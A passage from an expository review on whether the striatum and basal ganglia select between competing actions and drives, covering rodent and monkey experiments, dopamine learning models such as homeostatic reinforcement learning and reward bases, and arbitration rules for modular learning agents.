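To test whether the striatum controls the order of syllables, which recordings cannot show, the researchers destroyed the dorsolateral striatum in other mice. These mice moved at about the same speed as before and used much the same syllables, but the order of the syllables became more random. They also failed to put together suitable sequences in response to smells.

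This is some of the best evidence that part of the striatum influences what an animal does next, not only how fast it does it, but it concerns very small choices. A mouse that rears when it would normally have run may still be looking for food, and the lesion experiments did not test whether it could still choose between looking for food and hiding.

### Whose rivals?

In *Diametric neural ensemble dynamics in parkinsonian and dyskinetic states*, Parker, Marshall and colleagues (2018) used miniature microscopes to record D1 neurons in 17 mice and D2 neurons in 21, typically more than 250 neurons per mouse in a session. Activity in both types began to rise about a second before the mouse moved. It was halfway to its peak 0.53 seconds before movement in D1 neurons and 0.48 seconds before in D2 neurons, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Activity in both types also tracked running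 speed equally well.

Parker and colleagues saw a problem with the idea that D2 neurons suppress competing actions. An animal usually performs one action and rejects many, so D2 neurons should be active more widely than D1 neurons and be less specific to the current movement. Instead, the active groups of both types were similar in size and equally specific.

The objection is strong against theories such as Mink's, in which the indirect pathway suppresses rival actions, but weaker against the 2001 circuit model. In that model, each action's D1 and D2 neurons receive the same salience, so both types are most active for the winning action, and most of the suppression of rivals comes from the subthalamic nucleus.

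The model thus predicts what Parker and colleagues found. But if D1 and D2 neurons are active together because they share an input, their joint activity is no longer evidence that D2 neurons suppress rival actions. It is consistent with a selector but doesn't favour that explanation over others.

### When dopamine is lost

Parker and colleagues then destroyed the dopamine neurons on one side of the brain and followed 25 of the mice. A day later, D1 neurons on that side were less active than before and D2 neurons more active, both at rest and during movement. Lowering the dopamine gain in the circuit model has the same effect.

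By two weeks, D2 neurons were still too active at rest, but their activity now barely rose when the mouse began to move, and their activity patterns differed less between movements. D1 neurons were still underactive, but their patterns remained distinct. Changing the single dopamine setting in the 2001 model would not make the D2 patterns less distinct. This change may be an adaptation to the prolonged lack of dopamine.

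L-DOPA is the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, and the brain converts it into dopamine. It corrected the balance between D1 and D2 neurons and mostly restored the D2 patterns. Drugs that imitate dopamine at only one type of receptor did less to restore these patterns. At a higher dose, L-DOPA caused involuntary movements of the face, limbs and trunk. D2 neurons were then underactive, while D1 neurons were overactive and had lost their usual coordination. Similarly, the simulated circuit releases losing actions when its dopamine setting is too high.

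The effects of drugs on healthy mice fit the gain less well. A drug that acts on D1 receptors should have excited D1 neurons, but Parker and colleagues found that it reduced striatal activity.

### Pushing a choice one way

In 2012, Tai and colleagues gave mice a choice with a measurable right answer, which the stimulation experiments described so far had not done. The mice chose between a left and a right port, only one of which was likely to give a reward, and the better side changed from time to time. On some trials, the researchers briefly stimulated D1 or D2 neurons in the dorsal striatum of one hemisphere as the mouse was choosing. Stimulating D1 neurons made the mouse more likely to choose the port on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere, and stimulating D2 neurons made it more likely to choose the port on the same side.

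The size of the effect depended on recent rewards, as though stimulation had added a fixed amount to the value of one option. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the chance of choosing left is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d*))

where *d* is how much more the mouse values left than right, and stimulation adds 1 to *d*. A mouse with no preference would go from choosing left 50% of the time to 73%. One that already strongly preferred left, with a *d* of 3, would go only from 95% to 98%.

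In the selector theory's terms, Tai and colleagues had strengthened one bid, which an urgency signal that supports both options equally could not do. But Kravitz and colleagues had found that stimulating one side of the striatum also makes mice turn, and a push to turn right would most affect an undecided mouse. Stimulation had a much weaker effect once the mouse had begun its response, which suggests that it acted more on the decision than on the movement, although a push early in a turn could also have more effect than a late one.

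In a 2022 study by Bolkan and colleagues, mice ran down a virtual corridor with visual cues on both sides and had to turn towards the side that had shown more of them. Silencing the direct or indirect pathway in one hemisphere of the dorsomedial striatum strongly biased the turns, in opposite directions for the two pathways. The effects were much smaller in easier versions of the task, which involved similar sights and movements but no counting. This makes it less likely that the pathways simply drive turning, because silencing them should then have had a similar effect in every version.

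The effects also varied within the demanding task, according to a statistical analysis that divided the trials by the strategy the mice seemed to be using. Silencing had large effects in one of the two states in which the mice relied on the cues, and smaller effects when they tended to repeat their last choice. This fits poorly with the selector theory, in which the basal ganglia contribute to persistence as well as choice. However, Bolkan and colleagues silenced only the dorsomedial striatum, so another region of the striatum might support repetition.

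In 2018, Yartsev and colleagues tested the striatum's role in weighing evidence. Rats heard clicks from both sides and had to choose the side with more. Neurons in the front part of the dorsal striatum gradually changed their firing as the evidence built up, and inactivating the region impaired the rats' decisions. Brief inactivation affected their choices throughout the time they were listening, so the striatum was not just receiving a finished decision.

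This supports the idea that the striatum helps weigh evidence, even if the output nuclei reflect the result only when the animal commits to a choice, as they did in Thura and Cisek's monkeys. However, the species and tasks differ.

### Two nearly identical reaches

Most experiments compare actions as different as walking and grooming. *Conjoint specification of action by neocortex and striatum* argues that such comparisons cannot distinguish between the theories, because very different actions should produce different striatal activity whether the striatum selects them or specifies how the body carries them out. The paper comes from the laboratory of Joshua Dudman, who helped develop the vigour view.

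Two similar actions make a better test. A region that specifies movement should be active in nearly the same way for both, while activity in a region that selects between them should differ, according to Janelia, the research campus where Dudman works. Dudman's group therefore trained mice to reach for a joystick in one of two nearby positions and pull it. *Research Rewrites Striatum's Role in Action and Movement*, from Neuroscience News, reports that activity in the striatum and the motor cortex was the same for both positions, which the researchers took as evidence that the striatum specifies movement.

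The gradual overlap that Klaus and colleagues found supports the same conclusion. Similar actions share the most neurons, even though they often exclude each other, as when reaching for a cup or for the glass beside it. We would not expect this if the striatum had a separate channel for each action. *Exploring the role of striatal D1 and D2 medium spiny neurons* suggests changing the model so that each action uses several channels and similar actions share some of them. But then suppressing the losing action would also partly suppress the winner. Alternatively, the striatum may not choose between such similar actions at all, which would fit Redgrave and colleagues' idea that its motor region selects a part of the body.

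*Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, from December 2025, complicates both positions. Striatal neurons did distinguish minimally different actions of the same limb, and their activity reflected the coming action well before it began. The researchers also identified small groups of neurons linked to particular actions and manipulated them during those actions. Both D1 and D2 groups controlled the action they were linked to. This fits a circuit in which each action has its own D1 and D2 neurons better than one in which D2 neurons mainly restrain other actions. But controlling the force and detail of a movement already under way goes beyond selecting an action.

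*Shared striatal neurons exhibit context-specific dynamics for internally and externally driven actions* (2025) reports that the same neurons in the dorsolateral striatum were active whether an animal acted on a cue or started by itself, but that their activity before the action differed between the two cases. This pattern might appear in a region that selects actions, if bids from different sources converged on one channel, but it might also appear in a region that carries out actions chosen elsewhere.

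### What would count against selection

The clearest evidence against the theory would be an animal that still chose normally without its striatum. *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall* (2025) reports a similar result for one region at the back of the dorsomedial striatum. Animals needed the region to learn a response to a visual cue, but not to produce the response after learning it. The region might therefore train other parts of the brain to produce the response. But a different part of the striatum could still have selected the learned response, and the task did not make animals choose between two strong drives.

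Results from Tai, Yartsev and Bolkan's groups indicate that changing the activity of an action's neurons can alter the odds of choosing that action. Had it altered only the action's speed, that too would have counted against selection. The striatum clearly affects speed as well. *Differential modulation of movement speed with state-dependent deep brain stimulation* (2025) summarises work on rodents in which stimulating direct-pathway neurons increased speed during fast movements and reduced it during slow ones. That is hard to explain if the direct pathway only opens a gate. Overall, the evidence suggests that the striatum influences both choice and vigour, probably to different degrees in different regions.

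### Left and right are not hunger and thirst

In the experiments on choice, going left and going right earned the same kind of reward. These experiments show that the striatum can favour one way of satisfying a drive over another, but they don't show that it arbitrates between drives. Even in Cui's experiment, where the mice alternated between working for food and collecting it, both activities served the same drive.

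*Multiplexed action-outcome representation by striatal striosome-matrix compartments* (2022) is a partial exception. Mice foraged in a task where they could receive either a reward or an unpleasant puff of air. Neurons in the striosomes, the patches that help to regulate dopamine neurons, responded more strongly to both outcomes than neurons in the surrounding matrix did. Information about good and bad outcomes therefore reaches the striatum, but the study recorded responses to outcomes that had already occurred and did not test whether these neurons determine if a mouse takes the risk.

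Tai's method could be adapted to test drives by offering a hungry and thirsty mouse food on one side and water on the other. Stimulating one hemisphere would bias the mouse towards one side regardless of what was there, so the experimenter would have to swap the food and water between trials. If the striatum compares the strengths of the two drives, a fixed amount of stimulation should easily sway a mouse that is about equally hungry and thirsty but rarely draw a very thirsty one away from water.

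## Whether competing drives share one scale of value

To weigh hunger against thirst, the striatum would need to represent both on one scale. Such a scale would not by itself show that hunger, thirst and fear are parts of a single objective, such as reward or bodily well-being, that the brain tries to maximise. That claim is much stronger than the selector theory needs, and the evidence for it is weaker.

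### The idea of a common currency

Researchers in animal behaviour proposed a common scale of value before neuroscientists did. David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in 1975 that an animal's tendencies to do incompatible things must become comparable somewhere, because only one of them can control the body at a time. In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed comparing them by their effect on the animal's expected future reproductive success. A meal and a minute in hiding, for example, both change how many offspring the animal can expect to leave. A meal adds more for a starving bird than for a fat one, so its value depends on the bird's state. Biologists can use this unit to judge an animal's decisions, but a bird can decide well without being able to estimate its own reproductive success.

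Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the intensity of neural firing could serve as a common scale. They borrowed a model by Koechlin and Burnod in which the pattern of activity across a group of cortical neurons carries the content of a signal, and the overall intensity of firing carries its importance. The commands for feeding and fleeing could then have completely different patterns, and the striatum would only have to compare their overall intensities. In support, they cited recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys, where the strength of the combined signal from a group of neurons influenced when the monkey moved rather than where.

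Those recordings are ambiguous, because an urgency signal would also affect when a monkey moves. Total firing depends partly on how many neurons a command system has, so a large system firing moderately would prevail over a small one firing hard unless the connections to the striatum corrected for size. Redgrave and colleagues expected evolution and learning to adjust the strength of each input, so firing might become a common currency only after this weighting.

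### Three claims about a single scale

The idea that drives share one scale can mean any of the following:

1. The brain compares bids on one scale at the moment of choice.
2. An observer can describe the animal's behaviour as maximising one quantity.
3. The animal's brain computes that quantity and uses it to choose.

The first claim can be true when the third is false. For example, the Khepera robot compared its saliences on one scale, but its program did not calculate how well the robot was doing overall.

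The first claim does not guarantee the second either. Suppose feeding outbids drinking by 0.6 to 0.5, and drinking outbids hiding by 0.5 to 0.4. But seeing a burrow reminds the animal of predators and lowers its bid for feeding to 0.3, so hiding outbids feeding. The animal then prefers food to water, water to the burrow, and the burrow to food. It compares bids on one scale each time, but no fixed scores for the three options could produce all three choices.

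The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. In Richman and colleagues' landscape model of hunger and thirst, the ball that represents the brain's state tends to roll downhill, but nothing has to compute its height. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that any system that settles into a stable state can be redescribed this way, using an energy function that falls as the system settles. A system that keeps cycling has no such function, because its energy would have to fall throughout the cycle and still return to its starting value.

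### Persistence as a test

Two hypothetical animals are equally hungry and thirsty and see the same food and water. One has been eating and keeps eating, while the other has been drinking and keeps drinking. If the animals maximised a quantity that depended only on needs and cues, both should do the same thing.

Adding a penalty for switching makes the behaviour fit a single objective again. Suppose eating is worth 1.0, drinking is worth 1.1 and the penalty is 0.3. The eating animal gets 1.0 by continuing and 0.8 by switching. The drinking animal gets 1.1 by continuing and 0.7 by switching. Both animals therefore maximise value minus penalty by continuing.

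Switching between food and water sometimes takes real effort because the water is a long walk away. In Richman's experiment it probably took very little, since both spouts were right beside the mouse's mouth, yet mice with balanced needs usually repeated their previous choice. An observer could use those choices to infer a switching penalty, but it would only redescribe them unless an estimate from one experiment predicted behaviour in another, such as how thirsty a mouse has to be before it leaves its food to cross a wider gap.

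The circuit model produces persistence without calculating the effort of switching. Because its thalamic feedback depends on dopamine, a drug that alters dopamine could make an animal more or less persistent even if the water stayed in the same place. This change would be surprising if persistence reflected only the physical effort of switching, although the drug might also change how much effort the animal is willing to make.

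### A single distance from many set points

Keramati and Gutkin developed the third claim into a mathematical theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Each variable that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, its ideal level. A single number, D, measures how far the animal's whole internal state is from all its set points. Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, but it combines hunger, thirst and every other need, so "distance" is a clearer name here. The two main equations are:

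- D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)
- reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the animal's internal state, hᵢ is the current level of variable *i*, and hᵢ* is its set point. K is the change that an outcome, such as a mouthful of food, makes to the internal state. The constants *n* and *m* determine how deficits combine. The reward is how much the outcome reduces the distance.

When *n* and *m* are both 2, D is straight-line distance. For an animal with a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 4, D is √(9 + 16) = 5. One unit of food reduces D to √(4 + 16) = 4.47, giving a reward of 0.53. One unit of water instead reduces it to √(9 + 9) = 4.24, giving a reward of 0.76.

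The reward from food also depends on thirst. If the water deficit were 8 instead of 4, the same unit of food would give a reward of only 0.30. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of such competition, including that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But drives that inhibited one another directly would have the same effect, so these findings do not show that the brain computes a total.

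With straight-line distance, an animal that has only one need gets a reward of exactly 1 from each unit of food, however hungry it is. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by making *n* larger than *m*, and both larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, one unit of food gives a reward of 7 when the deficit is 4, but only 3 when the deficit is 2. Large deficits then count disproportionately, which also makes the animal avoid risky options that might leave it very hungry.

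The theory's main mathematical result is that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its distance from the set points small over time, provided it discounts later rewards. Suppose the distance falls from 4 to 0 in three steps, either as 4, 1, 1, 0 or as 4, 4, 4, 0. Without discounting, both routes earn a total of 4, because the total depends only on the first and last distances. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the first route earns 3.81 and the second 3.24, so the animal earns more by reducing the distance early.

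This proof shows that reward defined this way would serve the body well, but not that the brain computes it. Animals do not respond to the true reduction in distance. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water piped into the stomach, though both relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain estimates the effect of food or drink from its taste and other sensory properties. On this view, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate its nutritional value.

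To explain overeating, they also add a bonus for very palatable food, regardless of need. Simulated animals with this bonus keep eating beyond the set point. They still maximise reward, but no longer minimise their distance from the set point, which was supposed to explain reward.

Another difficulty arises when two needs are almost equally strong. The table shows the choices of an animal that always takes whichever unit brings more reward, and eats when the rewards are equal.

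| Food deficit | Water deficit | Distance | Reward from food | Reward from water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5.00 | 0.53 | 0.76 | Water |
| 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Food |
| 2 | 3 | 3.61 | 0.44 | 0.78 | Water |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Food |

Under these equations, the animal alternates between eating and drinking. Looking further ahead would not change this, because keeping the deficits as equal as possible gives the smallest distance at every step. Richman's mice instead made long runs of the same choice. A selector with persistence could turn the alternating values into runs, but then the animal would no longer minimise its distance. The equations could instead include a switching cost, but measuring that cost independently would be a problem.

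### A separate value for each need

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns separately about each kind of reward and combines the results only when it has to choose. They start from temporal-difference learning, the standard account of how dopamine teaches the striatum. In that account, an animal learns a value V(x) for each situation *x*, which is the reward it can expect from then on. It corrects this value using the reward prediction error:

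δ = r(x) + γV(x′) − V(x)

Here r(x) is the reward received, x′ is the next situation and γ is a discount for later rewards. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and V(x) rises. The reward-bases model repeats this calculation for every kind of reward, *i*:

- δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)
- change in Vᵢ(x) = αδᵢ
- V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

The learning rate α sets how much each error changes the stored value. The weight mᵢ is the current strength of the matching need, such as hunger for food. In the example below, the stronger need has a weight of 1 and the weaker need 0.5.

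| | Food value | Water value | Total when mainly hungry | Total when mainly thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Stream | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

An animal that stores separate values chooses the stream as soon as thirst becomes its main need. An animal that learned only the totals while hungry remembers 4.5 for the orchard and 2.5 for the stream, so it goes to the orchard. Repeated visits while thirsty would lower the orchard's stored total towards 3, which is still above the stream's 2.5. The animal would discover that the stream is better only if it tried it.

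The reward-bases model still compares options by a single total, so it satisfies the first claim. But that total depends on the animal's current weights, and the model has no permanent measure of overall welfare. If the weights never changed, the model would learn the same values as the standard account.

### Where the two models differ

The models can be hard to tell apart when outcomes are small. Keramati and Gutkin show that the reward from a small meal is roughly its size times a weight that depends on the animal's deficits. With deficits of 3 for food and 4 for water, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, close to the exact rewards of 0.53 and 0.76. If the reward-bases model used those weights, it would make nearly the same choices. But its weight on food would have to depend on thirst, falling to 0.35 if the water deficit doubled. The predictions in the table assume that each weight depends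 only on its own need.

| Situation | Keramati and Gutkin | Millidge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A hungry animal becomes thirstier | Food becomes less rewarding | Food keeps its value |
| A portion is much larger than the need | Reward falls and can become negative | Reward grows with the portion |
| The animal has a need it has never felt before | Stored values mislead, unless the animal predicts the outcome and recalculates its reward | Choice adapts at once |
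| A cue predicts a need that has not yet arisen | The animal can learn to prepare | The animal has little reason to prepare |
| Dopamine signals | One error in the total | Errors that differ by kind of reward |

In the earlier example, six units of food would turn a food deficit of 3 into an excess of 3, so the distance would stay at 5 and there would be no reward.

An experiment with salt supports the prediction that choice adapts at once to a change in need. Rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then gave the rats drugs that mimicked severe salt deprivation, a state they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they could learn that salt now tasted good. An animal that had stored only one total value for each lever would have kept avoiding it.

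To reproduce this result, Millidge and colleagues had to assume that rats are born with a separate value for salt. The result could also be explained if a rat remembers that the lever leads to salt and works out what salt is worth now, and Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that does this. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies their theory to dopamine responses in animals that need salt. The experiment rules out the simplest form of learning, but it doesn't rule out that the brain combines all drives into a single distance from the body's ideal state.

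Millidge and colleagues argue that their reward-bases model needs less memory than another alternative, the successor representation, which stores how often each situation leads to every other. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of reward, the two performed about equally well, but the reward-bases model stored 108 numbers and the successor representation stored 1,296. The lower memory requirement makes the reward-bases model more plausible for the basal ganglia, but it is not evidence that the brain uses this model.

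Evidence that animals prepare for future needs favours Keramati and Gutkin's account. In an experiment they discuss, animals were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves before they got cold. If the weight on warmth depended only on the current need, the cue should not have motivated them.

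The warming might have been a learned reflex that did not involve calculating reward. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn a deliberate action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. Observing this would be stronger evidence for their account, but it would involve only one need. To test whether the brain combines different needs into a single total, an experimenter could make a hungry animal thirstier and measure whether food became less rewarding, while checking that thirst had not simply reduced its hunger.

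### How bids are learned

Dopamine helps strengthen cortical connections onto D1 neurons, so a better-than-expected outcome can make the same situation produce a stronger bid next time. Redgrave and colleagues also expected some inputs to the striatum to supply context that raises or lowers a command's salience.

The strength of a need affects learning as well as choice. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish were more likely to choose a stimulus they had first encountered when hungry than an equally palatable one they had first encountered when full. Dopamine signals show a similar effect. When animals were hungry during training that paired a cue with food, their dopamine neurons later responded to the cue. When they were full during training, the neurons responded only to the food, as though the animals had learned nothing about the cue.

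A version of the reward-bases model captures this by multiplying each prediction error by the current need:

adjusted error = mᵢδᵢ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a food error of 1, a hunger weight of 1 would raise the stored value by 0.1, while a weight of 0.2 would raise it by only 0.02. Two equally nourishing foods could therefore produce different bids because the animal was hungrier when it found one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bids accurately measure each action's current benefit to the animal.

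Some learning may not involve value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one port after mostly low tones and another after mostly high tones. Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose after rewards and fell when an expected reward did not come, as the standard account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, it rose mainly when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere.

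The signal in the tail depended on how predictable the movement was. It shrank as the mice learned the task and was smaller when a mouse had made the same movement after the same sound on the previous trial. It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Rewards larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore interpret the signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action.

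When researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a particular choice after a sound, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect. Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and never became as accurate. The researchers' simulations suggest that an animal cannot learn to seek reward from this dopamine signal alone, because the signal strengthens whatever the animal already does, but that it can consolidate choices the animal already makes often because they were rewarded.

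An action could therefore gain a stronger bid partly because it is a habit. The basal ganglia could still compare that bid with others on one scale, as the first claim says, but salience would not be the same as value, because part of the bid's strength would not represent expected reward. This kind of repetition links an action to a sound over many trials, unlike the persistence discussed earlier, which prolongs the action under way.

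### One dopamine signal or several

If the brain learned only a single total, we might expect dopamine neurons to signal errors in that total whatever the reward was. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* provides some evidence that fits this. It compares two gambles with the same average volume of reward, 0.65 ml. One gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml. A learning model trained on the animals' dopamine responses assigned a higher value to the second gamble, consistent with the value implied by the animals' choices. The dopamine neurons therefore tracked subjective value rather than volume. But both gambles involved the same kind of reward, so the result does not show how the brain compares different needs.

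Recent work also supports the standard account. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports a mouse study in which researchers replaced water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine axons, and says the findings strengthen the case for reward prediction errors.

Evidence for separate signals comes from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, recorded by Lak and colleagues and reanalysed by Millidge's group. Pictures signalled how much juice or banana the monkey would get. All 19 neurons responded more when the monkey valued the coming reward more, but in seven the size of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. One neuron fired less than usual when a picture predicted the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward.

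Few neurons specialised completely in food or drink. Most seemed to carry a mixture of errors, and Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network can learn separate values from such mixtures. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* concludes that dopamine's broad projections could, in principle, carry several errors at once. The monkey data suggest that the neurons share some information about overall value and also distinguish between rewards. But the data come from one animal, whose hunger and thirst the researchers did not vary.

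Experiments that vary an animal's needs fit the reward-bases model better than a standard model with fixed rewards. Mamaligas and colleagues, for example, found that dopamine responses to food cues depended on hunger, and responses to water cues depended on thirst. In another experiment, rats that had eaten their fill of one reward released less dopamine when the lever for that reward appeared, even on the first trial, before they had received it again. Millidge and colleagues reproduced this pattern with the reward-bases model, but they chose the model's weights to fit the data.

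The division is clearer in fruit flies, where different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli. Most of these neurons connect with output neurons in their own compartment of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. This arrangement closely matches a version of the reward-bases model with one circuit for each reward.

Differences among dopamine neurons do not always imply different needs. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each neuron calculates its error from only some features of the situation. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes how these features would depend on which part of the striatum supplies the neuron's input. Two neurons could then respond differently to the same reward because they predicted it from different information. Millidge's group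 checked whether the monkey's neurons just preferred particular pictures, but found that the value and type of reward explained their firing more simply.

Dopamine can also signal errors that have little to do with reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. In 2006, Redgrave and Gurney argued that the dopamine burst often comes too soon for the animal to have identified what happened. They suggested that the burst helps the animal discover which of its recent actions caused an unexpected event. Their proposal fits dopamine responses to surprising neutral events, but it less easily explains why other responses vary with subjective value.

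### Value that depends on the movement

The brain may not have a single value signal even for one kind of reward. Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026), in *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*, recorded from eight regions while monkeys learned which stimuli led to reward and responded with an eye movement or a reach. The patterns of activity that represented value were largely different for the two movements, even in limbic regions that researchers usually associate with a general value signal. The researchers recovered much less information about value when they used the pattern for one movement to read value during the other.

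*Reward-based decision signals in parietal cortex* (2015) had earlier found a similar separation in one area, the parietal reach region. Neurons there represented how desirable a target was when the monkey was going to reach for it, but not when the monkey was going to look at it.

Signals with different firing patterns can still be compared. In the scheme that Redgrave and colleagues borrowed from Koechlin and Burnod, each command has its own pattern, and only the overall intensity of firing has to be comparable. A monkey could therefore represent the values of looking and reaching separately and still choose between them on one scale. The results in Giarrocco and Averbeck's preprint thus count more against a general value signal shared by all movements than against a common currency for selection.

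## Learning agents with separate drives and an arbiter

People who build learning agents also have to decide whether to put several goals on one scale. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. An action's value is the program's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in a given situation.

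An agent that needs food and water could have one learner whose reward combines both needs. It could also have two learners, or modules, each with its own reward, and an arbiter that chooses which module's preferred action to take. The second design looks more like an animal with competing drives, but its arbiter still needs a way to compare the modules.

### One reward or several

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise a scalar reward, which is a single number. One of their examples is an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They saw no special difficulty in having several goals, because one number can represent a weighted combination of them.

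Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive reward as a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective. Silver's group had treated multiple objectives as a special case of scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues considered scalar reward the special case, since a single number is a list with one entry.

Their main mathematical objection is that a weighted sum cannot select every sensible compromise. Suppose an animal must choose a valley for the dry season. The first has 10 units of food and no water, the second has 10 units of water and no food, and the third has 4 of each. Only the third keeps the animal alive. If the weights are *w* for food and 1 − *w* for water, the valleys score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third.

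This example assumes that the animal must stay in one valley. If it could split its time equally between the first two, it would average 5 units each of food and water and do better than in the third. A scalar reward also doesn't have to be a weighted sum. It could equal the increase in the lower of the two totals, which adds up to 4 in the third valley and 0 in the others. But then the reward for a mouthful of food depends on what the animal has already eaten and drunk, so the learner must track both. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward works in a similar way. Much of the mathematical dispute therefore depends on what the agent can sense and remember.

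Strict priorities are harder to represent. If an agent would not accept even a tiny increase in danger for any amount of food, no single number can capture its preferences when both quantities vary continuously. Engineers can sometimes approximate a strict priority by capping one of the reward terms. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, describes a search agent that earns between 0 and 1 for its answer and up to 0.25 more for its progress in finding information. A perfect answer always earns more than a completely wrong one, but an answer that scores 0.5 with no bonus earns less than one that scores 0.3 with the full bonus.

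Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single signal cannot combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. This is unconvincing as it stands, since one reward could penalise an injury more heavily than a missed meal. Different time scales cause more trouble if the drives discount the future at different rates. Suppose resting is worth 3 to a drive that halves a reward's value for each day of delay, and digging a burrow is worth 2 to a drive that reduces it by only a tenth. The animal rests today because 3 is more than 2. It plans to dig tomorrow, because digging tomorrow is currently worth 1.8 and resting tomorrow only 1.5. When tomorrow comes, the values are 3 and 2 again, so the animal rests and keeps putting off the digging.

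The animal would need a reward that depended on its earlier decisions as well as its present situation to keep to its plan. But an arbiter that added up the drives' values would put off digging in the same way, so this need is not a reason to keep the drives separate.

The practical case for separate rewards is stronger, because an agent that receives them separately can adapt as soon as its needs change, as the reward-bases model of dopamine can.

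Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Evolution may favour a single outcome, reproduction, but animals learn from many separate rewards, such as social contact and relief from hunger. They accept that part of the prefrontal cortex might represent a common currency, but point out that the exchange rate between food and water would change with the animal's state. This counts against fixed weights but not against a scalar reward that depends on the animal's state, so this evidence does not settle the matter either.

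Their last argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They think designers will usually find it easier to specify several objectives than one reward that captures everything they care about. If the agent then does something undesirable, its designers can see which trade-off it made and adjust it. An agent with separate objectives could also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off, such as one between production and the safety of a parrot loose in a factory, and refer it to a person or shut down. However, a designer who leaves something out of a single reward could just as easily leave it out of a list of objectives.

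### Three ways to arbitrate

This example compares three rules an arbiter could use. A hungry and thirsty agent can eat dry seeds (A), eat watery fruit (B) or drink from a stream (C). Its food and water modules have learned these values.

| | A: seeds | B: fruit | C: stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Water module | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 14 | 9 |

Under the strongest-bid rule, each module proposes its highest-valued action and bids that action's value. The food module bids 10 for the seeds and the water module bids 9 for the stream, so the agent eats the seeds.

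Mark Humphrys, who is not the Humphries of the circuit model, devised a second rule called W-learning. The module with the most to lose wins. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, describes how modules can learn what they stand to lose:

1. Each module proposes its favourite action, and the agent carries out the proposal of the module with the highest weight in that situation.
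2. Every losing module compares the value it expected from its own proposal with the value of what actually happened.
3. It moves its weight towards the difference.
4. If its weight overtakes the leader's, it wins the next time the situation arises.

The leader keeps its weight unchanged. It loses nothing when its own action is chosen, so an update would pull the weight towards zero, and the lead would keep switching.

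In the example, food would lose 10 if the agent went to the stream, and water would lose 9 if it ate the seeds, so food wins again. The two rules can select different actions when one module would lose little by giving way. Humphrys gives a case in which one module values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. Choosing the strongest bid selects the first action. W-learning selects the second, because the first module would lose only 0.1 from that choice, while the second module would lose 0.9 from the first action.

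The third rule adds up the modules' values for each action and selects the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars proposed a version of it in 2003. This rule selects the fruit, which neither of the other rules can do because no module gives the fruit its highest value. A winner-take-all competition between two drives can therefore miss an action that serves both well.

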